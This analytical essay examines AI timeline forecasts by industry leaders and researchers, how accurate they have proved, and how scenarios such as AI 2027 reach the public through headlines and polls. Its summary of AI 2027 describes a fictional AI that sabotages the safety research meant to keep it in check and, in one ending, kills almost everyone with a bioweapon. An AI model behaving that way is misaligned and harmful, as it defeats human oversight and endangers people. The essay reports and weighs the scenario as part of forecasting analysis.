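Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, introduced the phrase "country of geniuses" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* to describe millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He wrote that such AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Anthropic used firmer language in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected AI of this kind in late 2026 or early 2027 and left out the warning about a longer wait.

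Amodei's remarks at Davos in January 2025 also reached readers in two versions. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes him as saying AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, repeats a report that he said two to three years, which would start the window a year later. "Better than almost all humans" is a lower standard than a Nobel Prize, though it covers many more activities.

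Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, is more careful about the milestone and gives a probability. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gives a 60% or greater chance that AI "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor" by the end of 2028. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* also reports a 30% chance by 2027. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, Clark gives 2028 alone another 30%, and the median falls in about September 2028.

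Clark says the forecast is based mainly on public information, so outsiders can check the reasoning. In one test, models try to speed up the code that trains a small language model. A person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. AI did worse than human researchers at fine-tuning small models, scoring 25–28% on a test where the researchers' versions score 51%.

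Clark concludes that AI can already automate much of AI engineering, and perhaps all of it, but that nobody knows how much of AI research it can automate. He thinks AI can't yet invent radical new ideas but may not need to, because the field advances mostly by making a system bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Inventions such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come only occasionally. AI that could do only the routine work would still improve itself, though more slowly. If Clark is right, AI could take over AI research well before it can match the best theoretical physicists.

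### Two kinds of AGI at Google DeepMind

Over a few months in 2026, Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, moved the midpoint of his AGI forecast about a year earlier. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, he expected AGI in about 2030, give or take a year. By October he expected it in two to three years, which means late 2028 to late 2029. Kanchwala notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier forecasts, so it is uncertain exactly how his forecast has changed over time.

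Legg, who co-founded the company with Hassabis, separates AGI into two levels. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* explains that minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI can do everything human minds can, including developing new scientific theories. Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after that level was reached. In November 2026, he provisionally raised the 50% to 65%, Digg reported.

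Hassabis's definition is close to Legg's full AGI. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, Legg's estimate of the gap between minimal and full AGI would put full AGI between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Unless Legg has since shortened that gap, he and Hassabis disagree by one to five years, although they co-founded the same company and presumably see much of the same internal evidence.

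Some leaders say AGI is already here. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) observes that neither gave a definition or a test. Even a test might not have settled the question, because a model's score can depend on the software used with it. On ARC-AGI-3, which requires an AI to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

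### Deriving relativity from what people knew in 1911

Hassabis's test is to train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. This differs from solving a famous open problem because nobody had asked Einstein to describe gravity as the curvature of space and time. With an open problem, somebody has already stated the question, and a proof either works or doesn't.

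Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, uses three kinds of reasoning to explain the difficulty. Deduction works out what follows from given assumptions, induction finds a general rule in many examples, and abduction invents an explanation for a puzzling fact. Einstein had too little data to reach his theory by induction, and he couldn't have reached it by deduction alone, because deduction needs assumptions to start from. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, concludes that a language model could plausibly do the deduction if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions, but could not have made the "jump" to them. He proposes that AI would need to learn from realistic simulations of the physical world as well as from text.

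Researchers have tried experiments like the one Hassabis proposed, mostly without success. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Nature*, describes a model that Michael Hla trained on material from before 1900. When Hla gave it a description of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, one of its responses described light as breaking up into many independent pulses. That is close to the idea of light quanta, but the model didn't develop it and mostly imitated old physics books. Nick Levine and colleagues trained another model on text from before 1930. It could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, apparently because some later text in its training data was misdated.

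These failures are weaker evidence about the strongest models of 2026 than they seem. Little of the text that modern models learn from dates from before 1911, so a model restricted to it will be weak for reasons unrelated to creativity. The cut-off year also affects how hard the task is. By 1911, Einstein had already published special relativity and the principle that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, so Hassabis's test gives the AI some of the ideas behind general relativity, while Hla's earlier cut-off made the task much harder.

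The test is also a strange standard for human-level AI, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it. An AI that fails could still outdo nearly all working scientists at nearly everything they do. AI could therefore match a good research group before it passes the test, though few tests would better show when AI can found new fields.

### The predictions that have fallen due

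In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", Altman predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems able to arrive at novel insights. The prediction came true in mathematics. The MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, who is sceptical about AI's ability to find general laws, considers AI's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture a real conceptual advance. According to 张, he thinks the AI introduced small new abstractions instead of just searching through possibilities, though it also combined ideas already in the literature. Altman's prediction was easier to fulfil because he didn't say which field the insights would be in or how deep they had to be.

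In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the 90% forecast as missed. According to figures collected by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of approved code at Anthropic was a little over 80% in May 2026. The company reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026. At Amodei's own company, then, the forecast came true up to a year after its later deadline. He hadn't specified whose code he meant, and most companies are presumably further behind.

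The 90% figure is also easy to mistake for a measure of research. Anthropic estimates that AI led only 26% of its research and development in August. The "country of geniuses" is therefore unlikely to arrive by early 2027. AI has met the required standard in mathematics, but Amodei's description covers most fields, and AI has no comparable record in biology.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that company leaders were slightly too optimistic about the past 18 months, while nearly everyone else expected too little progress. He estimates that what leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months. Their record looks much worse in AI Forecast Ledger, which had settled five forecasts by September and counted only one as a hit. The two results are compatible because the ledger collects the loudest predictions and counts one that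 comes true late as a miss. Its four misses also include a forecast about radiologists by Geoffrey Hinton, who doesn't run an AI company.

In September 2026, OpenAI's predicted date for its automated researcher was 18 months away. If Todd's rule held over longer periods, the researcher would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031. The rule comes from short-range forecasts, so applying it here is a guess, but the range seems more believable than the single month OpenAI gives.

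People who underestimated AI were sometimes wrong by far more. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers whose median forecast for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

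### What leaders know and what they gain

Company leaders see models months before the public does. They also know how much computing power is on order, which experiments have worked, and how much of the research is done by AI. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so on some questions its managers know more than any outside forecaster can.

They also benefit when people believe them, because short timelines attract investors and ambitious staff and make governments listen. Altman announced OpenAI's research goals on the day the company finished a restructuring that made it easier to raise money. The timing doesn't show he was insincere, since a company might naturally explain its plans on such a day. Hassabis said at Stanford that some of his peers are "way too certain", and that the public may be picking up on motives such as raising money. He competes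 with those peers, and four months later he too was forecasting AGI within three years.

A forecast carries little information if the speaker would probably have made it anyway. Suppose a listener gives AI research a 40% chance of becoming fully automated by 2029. If it will, a chief executive says "soon" 95% of the time. If it won't, the chief executive still says "soon" 70% of the time, because investors like to hear it. On hearing the word, the listener should raise the 40% only to

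(0.4 × 0.95) ÷ (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.7) ≈ 48%.

Statements that a company would rather not make are more credible, so OpenAI's admission that its agents still need frequent help is more convincing than its announcement that it had met its goal.

Company leaders tend to predict dates that are a little too early, but this doesn't have to be because they are dishonest. OpenAI's target of March 2028 is partly a plan, and the company directs staff and computing power towards it. People who run large projects usually finish later than they planned, even when they aren't trying to impress investors. Companies also plan in response to their rivals. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that he would have preferred scientists to build AGI together in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if it took perhaps ten years longer. He described the competition as close to life or death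 for the companies. Leaders therefore assume that this competition will continue when they set their dates.

Predicting short timelines also hurts the companies, since it frightens the public and invites regulation. It is hard to say whether the incentives, on balance, push leaders' forecasts earlier or later. The record suggests a modest correction, which is to treat a leader's date as the early end of a range. Over the past two years, ignoring the leaders altogether would have been a worse mistake than taking their dates at face value.

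### A threshold that Anthropic expects to cross

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic amended the securities filing for its planned stock market listing to say that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic said that, as the policy allows, it had based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

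The statement is therefore a forecast, not an admission that AI has already doubled the pace of Anthropic's research. It neither confirms nor contradicts METR's estimate. It makes sense to base a safety policy on an expectation, because a company that waited for proof might have no time left to prepare.

Investors may be pleased to read in the filing that progress is about to accelerate, but they can sue if it misleads them, so the company's lawyers have a reason to remove exaggerations. That makes the statement somewhat more trustworthy than a remark at Davos. Its main weakness is that it gives no date by which the company expects to see the speed-up, so nobody can score its accuracy.

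### Why some researchers expect a longer wait

Mullainathan has the most concrete evidence that today's AI lacks something important for science. He and his colleagues gave an AI model data on many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, to see whether it would discover the law of gravity. 张 reports that the model learned something from the data but came up with a different, wrong law for each system. A physicist would count this as a failure even if the predictions were excellent, because the value of Newton's law is that it also applies to planets nobody has seen yet.

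The experiment tested a model trained on orbits, so it doesn't prove that a large language model working as a research agent would make the same mistake. Such an agent could propose a single formula, test it on every system and discard it if it failed. But it would need a reason to prefer one law to many. Mullainathan thinks an AI scientist must combine existing human knowledge, real-world data and skill in handling mathematical objects, and that researchers should judge its theories by their simplicity and range as well as the accuracy of their predictions.

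Other sceptics argue that general intelligence is the ability to learn new things quickly from little experience, whereas current AI has acquired a huge number of skills slowly from vast amounts of data. On this view, doing well on more tests doesn't bring AGI much closer. The argument is somewhat persuasive in the natural sciences, where scientists may have only a handful of observations of a new phenomenon. It is less persuasive in mathematics, where AI has solved problems that practice on old examples had not prepared anyone to solve.

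Economists such as Jones and Tonetti expect a long wait for a different reason, which is that weak links slow the rest of the work. Ord's median forecast of 2038 is also later than any company leader's, partly because in most work AI has no quick way to learn from its mistakes. Both arguments could hold even if AI were good at abstract thinking, so a model passing the 1911 test wouldn't refute them.

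People inside the companies share some of these doubts. *The Cautious Optimist* (2026), Stellar Moments' summary of Hassabis's talk at Davos in January, reports that he called inventing hypotheses and theories the highest level of scientific creativity and said AI had not mastered it. He also considered it an open question whether AI could close the self-improvement loop without people. He and Mullainathan seem to agree fairly closely on what AI lacked. Hassabis expects researchers to supply it within about three years, although nobody has a trend line for progress on it.

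## How the forecasts reach the public

Most people learn of an AI timeline from a headline that gives a year and may leave out the rest of the forecast. The best-documented case is AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Almost a million people visited its website within weeks, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that US Vice President JD Vance read it. Many others only heard about it, often in a version its authors had never endorsed.

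### What happens in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. It draws on extrapolated trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Eli Lifland, a co-author, retells the plot on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). In his account, AI mostly gets better at coding until the end of 2026 and begins to speed up AI research. In early 2027 it comes close to fully automating coding, and China steals OpenBrain's model. AI then takes over the research, and by December 2027 it is superintelligent.

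Meanwhile, OpenBrain's staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging the research meant to keep it safe. With China only months behind, a committee of company managers and government officials votes on whether to slow down. The story then has two endings:

- In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on. AI builds up a robot economy in 2028 and 2029, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon.
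- In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain takes a few months to switch to a safer design, and its AI turns out to share human goals.

The authors thought the race ending more likely. They added the other partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. Lifland says they also tried to write a happy ending that didn't rely on solving the safety problem in two or three months, but couldn't make the politics believable.

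They never thought most of the details were likely. Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI develops, and he puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%.

### Why the title names 2027

When the AI 2027 group began writing in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and his co-authors' medians were mostly later. The group kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change", Scott Alexander wrote on launch day in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that he saw about a four-in-five chance of slower progress.

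The way the group wrote the story also favours early dates. At each step, the group mostly chose what seemed most likely to happen next, which leaves out shocks. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. None is likely enough to go into the story, but if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, and any of them could delay AI. Max Harms made a similar point in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. As far as he knew, nobody involved expected things to go as fast as the story depicted.

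The group was open about all this, though not where a casual reader would look. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after the title began circulating, it added a note to the foreword explaining that 2027 had been its most likely year and that its medians were "somewhat longer". Lifland thinks the name helped focus more attention on the date than the group had anticipated, and that some readers were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the median.

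### How a short delay became a long one

In January 2026, several news outlets reported that the group had postponed its forecast. Inc.'s *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) began by claiming that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. But in the scenario, an American company has just built a superhuman coder in April 2027, and almost everyone dies three years later, in only one of the two endings. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes April 2027 as the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction".

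The Guardian was more careful. Its story, which the Irish Examiner also ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, mentioned further down that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* wrongly described 2027 as "only a central estimate". A central estimate is normally a median or an average, and Kokotajlo had written in November that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published.

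Inc. and eWeek both gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence, which looks like a delay of seven years. The AI Futures Project explains in its correction how several outlets had gone wrong. They compared the old most likely year with the output of a new model, which is a different statistic. They also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the default settings used Lifland's inputs. The group's records allow a fairer comparison:

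| Forecast | April 2025 | January 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |
| Superintelligence, as a newspaper reader might compare the dates | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |

The AI Futures Project wrote to each publication. The only one that replied denied that anything in its article was wrong. The group accepted part of the blame because it hadn't prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year. That seems fair, since a journalist on a deadline who opens the website of Kokotajlo's organisation will naturally assume that the number on the front page is his.

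Reports of a delay also made more sense to people who didn't know the earlier history. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, judging by the probabilities he gave for 2040 at the time. By the end of 2022 it was 2027, more than forty years earlier than in 2018. The later postponement reversed about three and a half years of that shift.

News coverage changed direction in November 2026, when the military news site Defense One published *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) under a headline that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". The headline gave no probability, and its claim would be true even if the experts saw only a 5% chance. The AI Futures Project's own forecast that month was for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which is an easier milestone than superintelligence. That forecast applied only if nobody deliberately slowed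 development, a condition the headline omitted.

The group's forecasters never treated 2027 as certain or ruled it out, but headlines gave the impression that experts had predicted 2027, abandoned it and then returned to it. AXRP's interview with Lifland suggests that in early 2026 Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. In November, the group's forecasters gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028 if nobody slowed it down. That is a big change, but less dramatic than the headlines implied.

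The group next published AI 2040, in July 2026. Axios reports that it calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040. The year in this title is a goal, but people who remember AI 2027 could easily misread it too, as a forecast that has slipped by thirteen years.

### What the public expects

The public's timelines depend heavily on the question asked. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's three groups when AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more, with an 80% success rate. The median answer was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters.

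The groups hardly differed about the near future. The public expected AI to manage three-hour tasks by the end of 2026, and the other groups expected about three and a half hours. Going from three hours to eight by 2037 means the task length doubles about every seven years, far slower than anything METR has measured. The best public models reached 27 hours at 50% success in November 2026, which implies very roughly seven hours at 80%, so 2037 already looks about ten years too late.

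The public's average forecast for AI's impact by 2040 also barely changed, rising from 7.18 to 7.25 in nine months on a scale where electricity is level 8. Experts' forecasts moved almost three times as far, and superforecasters' more than five times as far.

Polls about AI in more general terms produce much earlier dates. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. After reading short descriptions of the terms, 49% expected "expert-level AI" within two years, and the same share expected "superhuman AI" within five. The institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, called the first group a majority, although 49% is slightly less than half.

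The answer options may also have affected the responses. For its questions about what AI can do, the Future of Life Institute (2025) divided the next nine years into two options but offered only one for any later date, apart from "never". Someone who expected 2036 had to choose the same answer as someone who expected 2100, and this list could have made near dates look normal.

In the 2023 AIMS survey of attitudes to AI and digital minds, Americans guessed how many years away various kinds of advanced AI were. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a median of two years for "artificial general intelligence" but five for "human-level artificial intelligence", leaving out people who answered "never". The two-year date passed in 2025. Most specialists use the two terms to mean much the same thing. The median for "superintelligence" was also five years. It seems likelier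 that people didn't distinguish between the terms than that they expected an instant takeoff. The survey didn't define the terms, as *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* acknowledges.

Americans also gave early dates in an older pilot study, described in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*. Their median probability for high-level machine intelligence was 44% by 2027 and 62% by 2037, earlier than AI experts forecast. By contrast, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) found that only 28.4% of Swedes expected AGI, and they tended to place it more than 20 years away. Swedes who knew more about AI gave later dates for its most advanced forms.

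In YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, 30% of Americans said AI was already better at thinking than the average college professor, and 29% said it was worse.

Taken literally, the American polls mean that about half the public expects expert-level AI in 2027, while the typical person expects AI to need another ten years before it can reliably do a day's programming. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. "Expert-level AI" may remind people of a chatbot that answers every question, whereas an eight-hour task with a required success rate makes them think about what could go wrong, so a public forecast is hard to interpret without the exact question.

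### Experiments with dates and names

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes an experiment that tested whether near dates frighten people into action. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. They randomly assigned people to read that experts expected "transformative AI" to cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read no timeline. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, rated their worry, and gave their views on policies such as retraining and a universal basic income.

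Shorter timelines generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs or more supportive of these policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three timelines and compared them with the control group, they found a modest increase in concern about unemployment caused by technology, but no change in policy preferences.

These results do not rule out small effects. If the four groups were equal, each had 610 people. An experiment of that size will usually detect a difference between two groups as small as about 0.16 standard deviations, or eight percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question. A near date might therefore raise support for retraining by three points without the experiment detecting it.

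Only the version with the latest date, 2060, significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more believable, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). The result could also be luck, since testing three versions at the usual 5% threshold gives about a 14% chance of at least one false positive on any single measure. The same article says that shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious", which is hard to reconcile with the study's abstract.

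The null result for policy fits Zhang's earlier work. In three experiments summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019), Zhang found that making people more aware of workplace automation didn't increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. But all these experiments took place before AI had solved famous open problems, and people might find a near date more believable now.

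There is less evidence about the effect of wording. A survey described in GovAI's *Appendix C* randomly used "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics" to test whether people associated the terms with different applications. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, asked several policy questions in more than one form and found that support for oversight persisted. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme, while jobs and children were the strongest.

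None of these studies randomly varied the term ("singularity", "takeoff", "superintelligence" or "AGI") while describing the same technology. "Singularity" may make a forecast sound like science fiction, and "takeoff" may make rapid progress sound inevitable, but these effects on the public are inferred. The AIMS results suggest that the choice of term can change a forecast date by years, though the survey didn't assign terms at random. A pollster could test this cheaply by giving all respondents the same definition and randomly varying the name.

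### Belief without attention

The AI Futures Project expected the public to pay more attention to AI than it has. It predicted that in 2027, 4% of Americans would name AI in Gallup's poll on the country's most important problem. In 2025 it defended this low figure on the grounds that the poll's results are hard to shift and climate change had just scored 1%. When the group graded its scenario so far in August 2026, public attention was its largest predictive error. It wondered whether it had chosen a poor measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier even though the poll result hadn't changed.

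Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expect the poll figure to rise more than twentyfold by January 2028. Their estimate in *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* is 11.7%, while the figure in the site's summary is under 0.5% for all technology issues together.

Another poll suggests that people can believe the most alarming forecasts without making AI a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on 3,008 registered voters surveyed between 29 May and 3 June 2026. While 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. Since 25% of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't list AI, only about 2% thought so and did list it. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction was likely, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. The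 difference may only be due to rounding.

"Don't care" in Jain's title is too strong. People may care about a danger and still rank rent and health insurance as their top two concerns, especially if they think they can do nothing about AI. But the poll is evidence against the idea that the public will demand action once it accepts a frightening forecast.

### Do vivid scenarios help?

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 so that people could examine a concrete future instead of arguing about vague ones. They compare it to the US military's war games about Taiwan, which are useful even though no war would follow the script. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio recommended the scenario on similar grounds, while noting that nobody has a crystal ball. The group has also run a tabletop exercise with congressional staff, journalists and researchers from the leading AI companies. Participants spend four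 hours playing out what might happen after the first superhuman AI coder appears. The games end in different ways, including a few in world war.

Concrete claims are also easier to check. The group offered $100 to anyone who found an error and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. It also looked for people to bet against. Diego Basch, for example, will win $100 if AI hasn't reached the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028.

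Critics worry about false precision, because adding detail to a story makes it less likely to be true but more believable. If there was a 20% chance of events moving as fast as in AI 2027, and a 10–20% chance of the AI having the goals it has in that scenario, the chance of both was only about 2–4%, assuming the two are independent, and every further detail lowers it. Lifland had hoped that other people would write rival scenarios, which would have made it obvious that AI 2027 was one possibility among many, but the ones that appeared disappointed him.

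The other worry, for which there is little direct evidence, is that people will stop listening when dates slip. The 2060 result in Menon and Zhang's experiment hints that people discount dates that seem too close. But Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that a slight majority of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, so most people had no reason yet to feel they had heard a false alarm. Steven Novella, a sceptical blogger, argues in *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026) that the date is a minor fault and that readers could add 20 years to the scenario. That is a sensible way to read a warning about how AI might go wrong, but it is less useful to a government, which needs to know whether it has two years or 20 when deciding what to do this year.

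The scenario seems to have worked best for people who read it in full or played through it, and worst for those who saw only the year. The same could happen with the forecasts of November 2026, which apply only if nobody slows AI down. If governments do slow it down, as the AI Futures Project now wants, 2027 may end without a superhuman AI researcher, and newspapers will probably report that the experts have delayed their prediction again.
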